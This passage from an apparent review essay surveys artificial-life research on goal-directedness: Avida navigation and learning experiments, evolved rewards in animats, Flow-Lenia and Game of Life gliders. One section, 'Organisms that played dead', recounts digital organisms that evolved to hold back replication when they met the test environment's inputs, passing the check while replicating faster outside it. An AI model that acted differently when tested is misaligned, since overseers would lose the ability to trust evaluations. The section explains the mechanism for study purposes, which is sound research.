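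They describe something close to function in Okasha's sense, and it belongs to a lineage. The statistic averages over all individuals and generations, so it cannot score a single bug. A population of bugs with fixed tables could have the same activity as a population of animals that plan.

Later versions often measure how common a component is instead of how often it is used. A genotype that makes up 10% of the population for 50 time steps and 40% for the next 50 accumulates an activity of 0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 25. Useless genotypes can also become common by luck, so a raw total is hard to interpret. Researchers compare it with a neutral control, in which chance alone determines which individuals survive and reproduce. Rechtsteiner and Bedau designed a general-purpose control in *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes* to isolate the "excess" activity,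 the part due to adaptation.

A high score may be weak evidence, even with a control. Channon reported that Geb, an artificial world, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass a test for unbounded evolutionary activity. This result led him to look for faults in the test, and he found two.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

A person wrote Tierra's first replicator, but replicators can also arise without a hand-written ancestor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits John Koza with an early demonstration, in which random search found self-replicating programs in Lisp.

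In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another. The simulation repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program and separates the halves. Since the code can overwrite itself, both halves may change. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

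Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then checked whether the replicators had been there from the start. They ran 1,000 soups for only 128 rounds, and replicators took over three of them. When they planted one working replicator in each soup, replicators took over 22% in the same time, so the short runs would have produced more takeovers if many soups had begun with a replicator. Takeovers also happened about as often without background mutation. They concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

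A follow-up from the same team at Google has revised that conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected a replicator only after it had taken over, when the soup became much easier to compress. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested for replicators directly by running a program against random neighbours five times in succession and checking how many of its bytes survived. This let them compare programs produced by interaction with programs generated at random.

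| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the writing position exactly one program-length away, at the start of the neighbour. Someone who knows the language can therefore choose a mixture of bytes that easily beats interaction. Interaction still does better than bytes chosen without that knowledge, so it helps the search, but it is less powerful than it had seemed. It is also necessary for a takeover, because a replicator can't spread without interacting with other programs.

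Whether replicators arise depends at least as much on the programming language as on the process. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long, and none arose spontaneously. None arose in a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator either, although replicators planted by hand often took over. Selection by replication can begin without a designed ancestor, but this seems to require a language in which replicators can be short.

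### Flow-Lenia

In Tierra the operating system gives each organism its boundary. *Flow-Lenia* attempts selection by replication in a world where bodies have to form by themselves. It changes Lenia so that matter moves between cells and never appears or disappears. Some of the rule's parameters travel with the matter, somewhat like genes. When matter carrying different parameters flows into the same cell, the cell adopts one set at random, with odds that favor larger inflows. One pattern can therefore convert another's matter to its own parameters, which is the only way it can grow in the basic version of the world.

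*Flow-Lenia* describes runs of 500,000 steps that start from 64 random patches. Occasional mutations change the parameters in a small square. Some parameter sets spread and others die out, and their history forms a branching tree. The number of coexisting sets rises less than proportionally with the mutation rate, which suggests that they compete. Some patterns in this world follow a chemical gradient to its source, but they came from a separate search that scored candidates on this behavior.

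To measure evolution in this world, the researchers used a "non-neutral" version of evolutionary activity. Whenever a parameter set's share of the matter rises, its activity increases by the total mass times the square of the rise. A jump from 20% to 30% adds 0.01 times the mass, while ten rises of one percentage point add only a tenth as much in total. Squaring means that slow drift adds little activity, but a set whose share merely fluctuates still gains activity with every rise. Squaring is a weaker safeguard than a control run with random selection.

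The results also depend on how one normalises them. Adding food, or regularly removing matter and adding new patches, raised total activity above that of the basic world but appeared to lower activity per unit of mass. The researchers also counted any two different parameter sets as different species, regardless of how small the difference was or how it affected the patterns.

Small design choices also have large effects. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) changed only the rule for resolving conflicts when matter meets. Averaging the incoming parameters produced almost no activity, because nearly every cell ended up with its own blend and no blend spread. The highest activity came from a new rule that also favours parameters suited to the local surroundings. Michel and colleagues adopted it partly for that reason,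 so their choice of rule favoured evolution, even though no pattern in their worlds has a target. They then ran an automated search for worlds with varied levels of activity and complexity.

In some of the worlds, large patterns absorb smaller ones in a way that resembles feeding. Michel and colleagues base this description on watching videos and do not report testing whether a large pattern changes course when its "prey" is somewhere else. That test would help distinguish pursuit from collision.

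## Avida: sensing, memory and navigation in evolving programs

Each organism in Avida normally has its own protected block of memory and its own simulated processor, so it must do its own copying. In Tierra, any program could run its neighbours' code, which allowed parasites to flourish. Avida's organisms live on a grid, where a new offspring takes over a cell and displaces any organism already there, so programs that copy themselves sooner leave more descendants.

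### Paying for tasks

Experimenters can also reward Avida's organisms for performing tasks. In *Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms* (2007), organisms received energy for reading two numbers and outputting their bitwise AND, which has a 1 only where both numbers have a 1 (1100 and 1010 give 1000). An organism with a larger reward executes more instructions in the same period, so it reproduces sooner.

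Avida's bonus for performing tasks is a designed objective. It can multiply an organism's speed many times over, which selects much as a score would, and whoever writes the task list decides what the bonus favours. Caltech stated that the evolution of such organisms does not proceed towards a target specified in advance. This is true in one respect, since Avida never ranks the organisms and picks winners, and a program can reproduce without performing any task.

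### Climbing a gradient

*E. coli* bacteria find food by comparing a chemical's concentration now with its concentration a moment ago. If it is rising, they keep swimming, and otherwise they tumble into a new direction sooner. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation*, Grabowski (2009) tested whether similar behaviour would evolve in Avida. Each organism had a randomly placed target cell and a sensing instruction that returned its distance from that cell, as a stand-in for concentration. It could step forward or tumble to face a random direction, and it earned a bonus for getting closer to the target.

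A single reading does not tell an organism whether it is heading the right way. In one version of the experiment, the sensing instruction supplied both the current reading and the previous one. In the other it supplied only the current reading, so organisms had to evolve their own way of storing the last one. Grabowski ran 50 populations of each version and scored organisms by their closest approach:

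score = 1 − (closest distance / starting distance)

An organism that starts 50 cells away and gets within 5 scores 0.9. Over the second half of the runs, the average score was about 0.90 with the built-in memory and 0.85 without it, so organisms evolve a one-step memory when it isn't built in, but they perform somewhat worse.

This score doesn't measure how an organism got close. When Grabowski made the sensor return random numbers, organisms evolved a route that ignored it. An organism that reaches the edge of the grid automatically turns to face the next available direction, so one that always runs forward follows the walls and occasionally cuts across the grid, passing near many possible targets. Wall-running also evolved when the sensor was only slightly unreliable. With errors of up to 10% and no built-in memory, one population in 20 reached the 0.90 that Grabowski required as evidence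 of gradient-climbing, and the organisms from the next two best populations were wall-runners. Scrambling the sensor is a better test than the score because it should impair a gradient-climber but not a wall-runner.

### The organism that counted its steps

Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, placed each organism alone on a grid with a winding path of food. A sensing instruction returned 0 on a straight stretch, 2 at a right turn, 4 at a left turn and −1 off the path. There were four paths, two with only right turns and two with only left turns, and each organism met one of them, chosen at random. The bonus followed a steep rule:

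bonus ∝ 2^(new path cells visited − steps off the path)

A single step off the path therefore halves the bonus. Repeated steps on the path earn nothing and incur no penalty.

Grabowski and colleagues ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 organisms for 250,000 updates. An update is the time organisms take to execute an average of 30 instructions each. Every population started from an organism that could only replicate.

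In one population, an organism followed the right-turn paths to the end and then turned back without ever leaving them, which earned the full bonus, even though no sensor reading marks the end of a path. The researchers had assumed that the best an organism could do was to follow the path, take one step off the end, detect the empty cell and stop, which is what they saw in other populations.

It did this by counting. The relevant code is a loop of 16 instructions, which works as follows on a right-turn path:

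1. The organism takes a step, and the loop adds 1 to a number that starts at 1.
2. Another instruction reads its own position in the genome, which is 128, and stores that as a second number.
3. When the two numbers match, after 127 steps, the program leaves the loop and goes on to complete its replication.

Both familiar right-turn paths have 127 steps after their third turn. The organism stores this length only as the position of one instruction in its genome. Around generation 9,625, a mutation inserted an instruction ahead of the loop and pushed the position-reading instruction to site 128. The mutated organism was the first in its lineage to manage both kinds of path. On left-turn paths, the same loop counts rotations on the spot, and the organism steps off the end as others do.

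The researchers had not rewarded counting directly and were surprised when it appeared. Counting still increased an organism's reward, because avoiding that last step off the path doubles the bonus.

### The same organism on new paths

On the right-turn paths where it evolved, the organism appears to seek food and recognize where it ends. Grabowski and colleagues then tested it on paths that its ancestors had never encountered.

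| Path | What the organism did |
|---|---|
| Familiar left-turn path, made longer | Followed it to the new end, took one step off and stopped |
| Familiar right-turn path, made longer | Turned back before the end, with food still ahead |
| Unfamiliar left-turn path | Turned the wrong way at the first turn, left the path and stopped |
| Unfamiliar, longer right-turn path | Followed it to the end and took one step off |

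The organism never replicated in the last case, although the result looks like a success. The start of this path did not match the familiar pattern, so the program never left its counting loop. It also failed to replicate on the unfamiliar left-turn path, where it needed the first turn to come after only two or three steps.

During evolution, "collect all the food without leaving the path" and "turn back when the count reaches 128" predicted the same movements on right-turn paths, so a perfect score there was consistent with both. The lengthened path distinguishes them, because an organism that fits the first description would keep going there, while one that fits the second would turn round. Inferring a goal from behaviour requires cases like this, in which the candidate goals call for different actions. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the predictive measure by MacDermott et al.,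 would probably also give the organism a high score for food-seeking if computed only on the familiar paths.

The organism reads the cues and does not just play back a fixed sequence of moves. On the lengthened left-turn path, it followed a stretch that no ancestor had met. It tends to stay on the path, but only on a narrow range of paths.

Even examining the program's instructions can mislead. Grabowski and colleagues disabled the instructions in the loop one at a time and listed those that each kind of path required. The list for right-turn paths left out the instruction that does the counting. Without it, the organism missed the second turn and wandered off, but it still replicated, which counted as passing. Retellings can also make the behaviour sound more purposeful than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the organism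 as stopping exactly at the trail's end, when it turned round at a fixed count and walked back.

### Learning what a cue means

The step-counter's ancestors always met the same cues, so evolution could build the right responses into the genome. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2019) made this impossible for turn cues. They assigned each organism two random numbers at birth, one meaning "right" and the other "left", and it could find out which was which only by trying. As before, the reward for following the trail well was extra speed, but here it went to the organism's offspring.

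Three strategies could take an organism to the end of a trail:

- **Error recovery:** the organism turns in the same default direction at every turn. If that takes it off the trail, it steps back and turns the other way. It never remembers the mistake.
- **Imprinting:** it links a number to a direction once, early in life, and keeps that link.
- **Relearning:** it forms a new link whenever the old one leads it off the trail.

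In their first experiment, Pontes and colleagues varied how predictable the start of the trail was, with 50 populations for each condition.

| Start of the trail | Populations that finished | By imprinting | By error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| First turn left, second right | 13 | 5 | 7, plus one hybrid |
| Length of the first straight gives the direction of the first turn | 23 | 3 | 20 |
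| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a random start, no population got past the first turn, although learning would have been just as useful. Pontes and colleagues argue that a predictable opening lets organisms first evolve simpler abilities, such as moving, sensing and backing up, which learning then reuses. All 21 lineages they traced support this, having evolved movement, then sensing, then reflexive navigation, and then learning. In one, a single mutation turned error recovery into relearning and raised the score from 81% to 98% of the maximum. The ancestors already had code for storing a cue, and the mutation made it run after a mistake.

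Learning did not make most of these organisms more adaptable. Only two populations in the first experiment evolved a form of imprinting that worked however the trail began, while the error-recovery organisms finished every trail the researchers tried. An organism that errs at every left turn but always returns to the trail also fits the classical idea of persistence fairly well, even though it learns nothing, so learning and goal-directedness need separate tests.

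In a second experiment, Pontes and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two numbers about 85% of the way along each trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn after a swap, and 10 of those could do it repeatedly. Organisms from these 10 could handle any number of swaps, entirely new numbers and any trail layout, although their ancestors had never experienced more than one swap in a lifetime. This is much better evidence of a general ability than the step-counter's perfect score, because these organisms succeeded in conditions well outside those in which they evolved.

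Pontes and colleagues also suggest that the organisms evolved an "intrinsic value system". An organism cannot sense its own score, but its program treats an empty cell as something to get away from, and that reaction teaches it the cue. The researchers add that this evaluation is implicit in the program rather than a separate part of it. The idea has some merit, because the organism's own code now contains the standard for what counts as a wrong turn. But that standard is fixed for life, so the organism can learn which turn leads to food and cannot learn whether food is still worth having. If an experimenter began rewarding empty cells, the organism would go on avoiding them, like the rat that presses its lever from habit.

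### Replaying evolution

Learning was rare, arising in about 7% of lineages in the first experiment and 2% in the second. One likely reason is that error recovery already works well, so learning adds little. Another is that learning depends on earlier mutations that may bring no benefit when they occur.

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) examined the second possibility by restarting evolution from different points in the past. They simplified the trail to a sequence of states, each with one correct instruction, and every extra correct move raised fitness by 25%. Of 200 populations, 16 evolved full learning and 140 relied only on error correction. The researchers then started 50 new populations from selected ancestors in each of four lineages that had evolved learning, and counted how many evolved it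 again.

From the original ancestor, the chance that learning would evolve was 8%. In each of the four lineages, a single mutational step raised it by between 36 and 64 percentage points. These four steps had no consistent immediate effect on fitness. Two were neutral, one was beneficial, and the one with the largest effect was harmful because it destroyed a partial form of learning the organism already had. In one lineage, learning appeared 91 steps after the decisive mutation.

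The four lineages were chosen because they were short and had succeeded, so they cannot show how common such jumps are. The estimates are also noisy, with only 50 replays per step. But a figure such as "8% of populations learn" applies only to a particular starting organism and environment. Two populations that behave alike can differ greatly in what their descendants are likely to do.

### Predators and prey

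Some Avida experiments give organisms no bonus. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), Wagner, Zaman and colleagues required organisms to collect ten units of food before they could reproduce, but otherwise let reproduction alone determine success. A mutation could give an organism an instruction for attacking others, and a successful attack made it a predator, which gained a tenth of the food its victim had eaten. This is closer to Tierra's selection by replication alone, although the researchers wrote the attack instruction and a sensor that can distinguish food, predators and prey up to ten cells ahead. They also made attacks fail whenever the prey population was below 700.

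Prey evolved for about 19,500 generations in 30 trials with predators and 30 without. They started out moving at random. By the end, 9.4% of the instructions executed by prey that had evolved with predators used information from the sensors, against 5.0% for prey that had evolved alone. The prey shifted to a way of life with much more movement in 27 of the 30 trials with predators and in none of the trials without them. Making the landscape more complicated by adding barriers had no detectable effect on how much the prey used their sensors.

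Wagner and colleagues call the share of instructions that use sensor data "behavioral intelligence". This share alone does not show that the information helps the prey, but a second test does. The researchers moved the prey to a world without predators and set the food sensor to always indicate that no food was in sight. Prey that had evolved with predators lost 9.8% of their fitness, while prey that had evolved without them lost about 0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Evolving with predators had therefore led prey to use sight to find food as well. In a world without predators, these prey usually outcompeted prey that had evolved without predators.

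This is good evidence that sensing guides the behaviour, and nobody had assigned a score for fleeing or looking. But the effect is modest, since even the best-adapted prey kept about nine-tenths of their fitness when blind to food. Most of their foraging success therefore did not depend on seeing it.

### Organisms that "played dead"

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which organisms appeared to hide their abilities. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations while preventing them from evolving to replicate faster. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminate the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

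Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the ordinary world. He changed the test to draw its inputs at random, as the ordinary world did, but the rates still rose. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the extra speed.

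Selection alone can account for this result, without any intent to deceive the experimenter, because the test removed every mutant that was faster during the test and kept those that were faster only outside it. An organism needed only to respond to particular inputs, with no representation of a test or of anyone running it. In the second version it did not need to recognise the inputs, because chance was enough. The account is an anecdote and gives no figures, but the mechanism is simple and convincing.

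Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the population itself and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Grabowski and colleagues avoided the problem because they tested the step-counter on new paths only after it had finished evolving. Performance on those paths had not affected which of its ancestors survived, so the lineage could not have adapted to the test.

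## Evolved agents that acquire their own rewards

The organisms that learned in Avida had a fixed standard for what counted as a wrong turn, built into the rest of their code. Some animats instead inherit such a standard as a separate part. Evolution sets what these animats find rewarding, and each one must learn how to get it.

### Living on an energy budget

Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger described in 1994, is a flat world of food and simulated animals that nobody has to score. As Griffith and Yaeger explain in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, each agent sees a strip of pixels showing the view from where it stands. An artificial neural network of about 50 to 200 simple units turns that view into seven behaviours: moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, giving off light and focusing. An energy budget does the rest:

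1. Every action costs energy, as does activity in the network, and agents lose a little even when idle.
2. Agents must find food to stay alive.
3. Agents that find a mate pass on their genes, which shape the structure of the offspring's network.

Genes spread when they produce networks that are good at finding food and mates. The agents also learn without reward, through a Hebbian rule that adjusts the connection between two units according to their joint activity.

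The designer still fixes a good deal:

- the senses, the seven behaviours and their energy costs
- the ancestor, a genome designed to approach green (food), turn away from and attack red (attacking agents) and try to mate with blue (mating agents)
- a minimum population, which the program maintains by breeding from a list of the best agents so far, ranked by a makeshift score
- a maximum population of 300, at which the agent with the lowest score dies whenever a new one is born

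The ancestor matters least, because random starting genomes led to essentially the same results on a less predictable schedule. The maximum population size matters more, because a designed score helped to decide which agents died once a population could sustain that maximum. Populations reached this point within the first half of each run, although Griffith and Yaeger say that a self-sustaining population has no fitness function.

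Griffith and Yaeger divided the food between two bands of equal size. When the bands received 70% and 30% of the food, the agents also split 70 to 30, close to what ecologists consider optimal. Then they changed the program so that it always replaced food in the band where an agent had eaten it, and nearly all the agents crowded into the richer band. The earlier match had depended on agents using up the food wherever they gathered, so it could arise across the population without any agent aiming at it.

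### An inherited evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, gave each agent two neural networks. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes how the networks work. The evaluation network rates the agent's current situation with a single number, and its weights (connection strengths) stay fixed from birth. The action network chooses one of four moves. Its starting weights are inherited but change throughout life.

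Suppose the evaluation network rates an agent's situation 0.3, then 0.5 after the agent steps towards a plant. The rise acts as a reward, so the action network changes to make that move more likely in similar situations. If the rating had fallen, the move would have become less likely.

The world contains food, predators and hiding places. Agents reproduce once they have stored enough energy, either by copying their genes with mutations or by combining them with a neighbour's. No outside score determines which agents breed. An agent whose evaluation network rated predators highly would learn to approach them and would probably leave few descendants, so selection acts on the reward through the behaviour agents learn from it. As *Learning and evolution* describes more generally, an animal's senses provide a huge amount of information that bears only indirectly on how well it is doing, and evolution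 may be able to turn this information into a reinforcement signal.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before going extinct. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, followed closely by those with learning alone, while those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman reported no variances or statistical tests and left out many of the settings needed to repeat the work. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run.

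| Agents | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Runs that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

The ranking of the three original groups held up, but these figures are weak evidence for the value of evolved rewards. Agents that only learned had no goals tuned by selection, yet adding evolution extended their survival by only about 60 steps. Replacing the neural networks with a short list of soft if-then rules added about 200 steps. Evolution also had little time to work, since Ackley and Littman's most interesting effects appeared in runs of over three million steps.

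One of these was a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that individuals first have to learn gradually becomes innate. Early in a run, the genes that made agents rate nearness to food as good varied little across the population, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Later this reversed. Mitchell and Forrest explain that agents at first needed this rating to learn to approach food, but it mattered less once their descendants approached food from birth. They add that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined its strength.

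The other effect was shielding. If an agent's inborn reactions are good enough, a bad evaluation network does little harm, so selection no longer removes it. An agent can then behave well even though learning from its own reward would make it behave badly.

### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, reduced the inherited reward to two numbers:

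reward = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

Both weights start near zero, and a child inherits them from its parent with random changes. The child's neural network starts out random, so it inherits no behaviour. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. At every step an agent has some chance of giving birth, which rises with its energy, and some chance of dying, which rises with hunger and age. A newborn takes 40% of its parent's energy.

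Kanagawa and Doya ran five populations in each environment for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations in the baseline world.

| Environment | Average lifetime (steps) | Reward for food | Reward for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, food scattered evenly | 6,300 | Positive, mostly large | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Smaller world, denser food | 121,000 | Slightly positive | No clear trend |
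| Larger world, sparser food | 5,700 | Positive | Mixed, slightly lower than baseline |
| Food concentrated in the centre | 74,000 | Hardly evolved | Hardly evolved |
| Food cluster that moves from corner to corner | 6,800 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

The clearest result is for the food reward. In the baseline world, the food weight became positive in all five runs, whereas when Kanagawa and Doya let the weights drift without selection, the weights spread out in all directions. Where food was easy to find, agents could live a long time whatever they found rewarding, and selection had little effect on the reward.

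The reward for movement is harder to interpret. Kanagawa and Doya expected it to be negative, like fatigue, because movement uses energy. A split of two runs to three is what chance would produce, though no baseline run ended with a strongly negative reward, which would presumably stop an agent from foraging. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a positive reward for movement helps newborns explore before they have found any food, but makes experienced foragers waste energy.

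The movement reward can easily outweigh the reward for food. An average baseline agent ate about one item per 1,000 steps. If both weights were 5, eating would yield an average reward of 0.005 per step, while a movement of strength 1 would yield 0.05. Such an agent would learn mainly to move and would eat largely as a by-product of moving.

In two further experiments, Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food. In one, it supplied a fifth of the normal energy, and the reward for eating it ranged from negative to positive. In the other, it was poisonous and drained the agent's energy, yet the reward for eating it became positive in most runs. The reward for normal food was larger, and the agents survived. Selection seems to have constrained the most important reward tightly and the others only loosely.

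### Fear of predators and attraction to pitfalls

In a follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) evolved predators and prey together and added two weights to the reward, one for being near prey and one for being near predators. A negative weight on predators represents fear.

In three of the five main runs, most prey feared predators. In the other two, most were attracted to predators and strongly attracted to other prey. In one run, a fearful lineage and a sociable one coexisted. The fearful prey turned more sharply when a predator was close, while the sociable prey formed larger groups. The fearful lineage eventually outnumbered the sociable one. Prey with opposite rewards can therefore survive the same threat, at least for a time, so an observer cannot simply deduce what an animal finds rewarding from what it needs to survive.

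Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that cost an agent 10 units of energy, the amount in ten items of food. In all five populations that survived, agents evolved a positive reward for being near pitfalls. Uneaten food had accumulated around the pitfalls, so agents could eat by approaching them, though many died there.

Kanagawa and Doya excluded most of the runs in which a population went extinct. In the environment with the most food, where extinctions were frequent, they used only 5 of 13 runs. The rewards they report therefore come mostly from populations that survived, and rewards that led to extinction are likely to be under-represented.

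### Populations that are never reset

Many evolutionary experiments restore the environment after each generation, so agents that eat everything leave their descendants no worse off. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier removed these resets in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023). Many agents share a large grid where resources grow in complex patterns. Each agent has an evolving recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its activity back into itself, and reproduces locally according to its internal physiology. The agents change their surroundings, which changes which agents do well. In *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hamon regards this feedback as a possible source of endless new adaptations.

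The populations foraged collectively in sustainable ways, but this doesn't show that any agent was trying to conserve food, any more than the agents in Polyworld were trying to spread themselves evenly. Without resets, a lineage that eats all the food around it may starve, so selection can favour restraint even if no agent's network represents the future food supply. The population also has to be able to die out, which Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found was often not the case in work on evolution and learning.

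In these studies, selection works on whole networks or on the rewards that train them, and neither requires the agent to represent a goal. Watson (2005), in *The Elementary Nature of Purposive Behavior*, addressed representation more directly by evolving mobile neural networks to see whether purposiveness and intentionality would emerge, as psychology and philosophy define them. Intentionality here means being about something, as a belief is about the weather. Watson holds that minimal neural structures can display it intrinsically, regardless of how an observer describes them. This is a much stronger claim than saying that an agent has an evolved reward, since even a very simple evaluation network can produce a number that improves the action network, and an evolved reward requires nothing more.

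### When an internal reward is worth having

An agent that has to learn may die before it has learned enough, a risk that a fixed response avoids by working from birth. An internal reward is most useful when conditions vary within a lifetime or from one lifetime to the next. Mitchell and Forrest note that learning can handle changes too fast for evolution to track. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation with moving food is not a proper test of this, because their newborn agents cannot inherit any behaviour and have to learn even in a constant world. The Avida organisms that had to learn their turn signals are better evidence, because they could inherit behaviour.

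Learning can also help when the environment is constant, if the right fixed response is hard for evolution to find. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) modelled a network with 20 connections and only one correct setting out of 2²⁰, about a million. Genes could fix a connection or leave it open, and each individual had 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. With ten connections correctly fixed and ten open, 1,024 combinations remain, so an individual has about a 62% chance of finding the right one. Without learning, having half the connections right would give no fitness advantage. Evolution found the full solution only with learning, and it then tended to fix the connections in the genes. An internal reward may therefore be useful for a while and later become unnecessary.

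*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes a related transition, in which animals first learn from rewards and then gradually evolve to learn from other information as well. Each new kind of information that speeds up learning makes the species less dependent on explicit reward.

The agent must also be able to sense something that predicts survival while it can still act. Kanagawa and Doya point out that an individual cannot learn from its own death, so prey can learn to avoid predators only if an earlier cue, such as the sight of one, is already unpleasant. Fear was stronger toward predators that were better at catching prey, which fits this explanation.

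Finally, an agent has to learn to forage before it runs out of energy. The child of a baseline parent with 20 units of energy starts with 8. It uses 0.002 to 0.003 units per step, so without food it would last roughly 2,700 to 4,000 steps. Its network updates once every 1,024 steps, which leaves time for two or three rounds of learning. Kanagawa and Doya found that this margin was narrow. When they doubled basic energy use, the population went extinct in nine of ten runs, and when they doubled the energy used for movement, it went extinct in all ten. With so little time to learn, an agent may benefit from a reward that arrives at every step, such as the one for movement, even if that reward is a poor guide later on.

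*Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* compares populations whose networks receive inputs from internal motivations with populations that lack these inputs. Both kinds died out when food was scarce and survived when it was plentiful, though with plentiful food the populations with motivations grew larger. Survival depended on the motivations only when the food supply was intermediate. These motivations are inputs to the network rather than rewards that train it, so the result supports the case for internal rewards only by analogy.

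### Rewards that mislead

None of these agents receives a reward for having offspring. In Kanagawa and Doya's work, the experimenters chose food, movement and nearby objects as the possible sources of reward, and evolution set only their weights. Selection could favour a liking for pitfalls because being near them led to food in that world. The agents had evolved to pursue a cue that usually accompanied reproduction.

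If someone moved these agents to a world where food was scattered evenly and the pitfalls remained, newborns would learn from their reward to approach a danger that brought no benefit. A fixed habit of approaching pitfalls would be just as harmful, but a learner might also get better at reaching them. Kanagawa and Doya did not test this, since they evolved a separate population in each environment and did not transplant any. Shielding could create a similar hazard. If the environment changed and made inborn reactions useless, agents would have to rely on a reward that selection had stopped maintaining.

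Some evidence comes from environments that changed during a run. In one of Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, predators with large mouths had evolved strong rewards for eating and for being near prey. The prey population suddenly collapsed, and the predators went extinct. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that being too greedy is not a stable strategy. That is plausible, but it rests on a single extinction, and random swings in the small predator population could also have contributed.

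One remedy is to let the reward change during life. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulated population whose members revise their own reward functions as they learn. The agents responded appropriately to new items in their world, and they gave up an initially rewarding behaviour that turned out to be harmful, which a fixed reward would have kept encouraging.

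Even a reliable reward affects behaviour only indirectly. Kanagawa and Doya's agents choose their movements from their senses and energy level, and the reward has an effect only when the network updates. If an experimenter set a trained forager's food reward to zero, the agent would keep seeking food at least until the next update. Until then, anyone who read its reward weights would wrongly conclude that it was not seeking food.

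## Measuring recovery from disturbance

An experimenter can read an animat's evolved reward from its genome, even if that reward doesn't reliably predict what the animat does. A glider in the Game of Life or a creature in Lenia has no such reward, but researchers can disturb it and see whether it recovers.

### Every disturbance next to a glider

In the Game of Life, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three of them are. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer (2014) worked out the glider's full cognitive domain, a term the biologists Maturana and Varela introduced for all the interactions that a self-producing system can undergo without losing its identity. Calling this "cognition" is controversial,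 and Beer offers "domain of interactions" as a more neutral name.

Beer counts the "off" cells bordering the glider's five "on" cells as part of the glider, because it falls apart unless they are off. Another 24 cells surround this larger pattern, and each can be on or off, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible disturbances. Beer applied each one to both of the glider's alternating shapes, the wedge and the rocket, with the rest of the grid empty. He counted the glider as surviving if it was still there after one update, in either shape and facing any direction.

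| Effect of the disturbance | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Glider carries on as if undisturbed | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| Same direction, different shape from the one expected | 21,112 | none |
| Direction reversed | 43,008 | none |
| Direction reflected, horizontally or vertically | none | 7,040 |
| Total survived | 72,440 (0.43%) | 22,496 (0.13%) |

The other 16,683,428 disturbances destroy both shapes. Like Orbium, the glider often keeps its form but changes course. Well over half of the disturbances that the wedge survives reverse its direction.

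These percentages make the glider look more fragile than it usually is. Beer gave every arrangement of the 24 cells equal weight, so on average half the cells were on. But a Game of Life grid soon settles into sparse patterns, where a glider would rarely meet such crowded surroundings.

The counts also cover only a single step. When Beer let the surroundings develop on their own, most of the surviving gliders soon died. Of the 72,440 disturbances that the wedge survived for one step, it survived 4,458 for two steps, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten.

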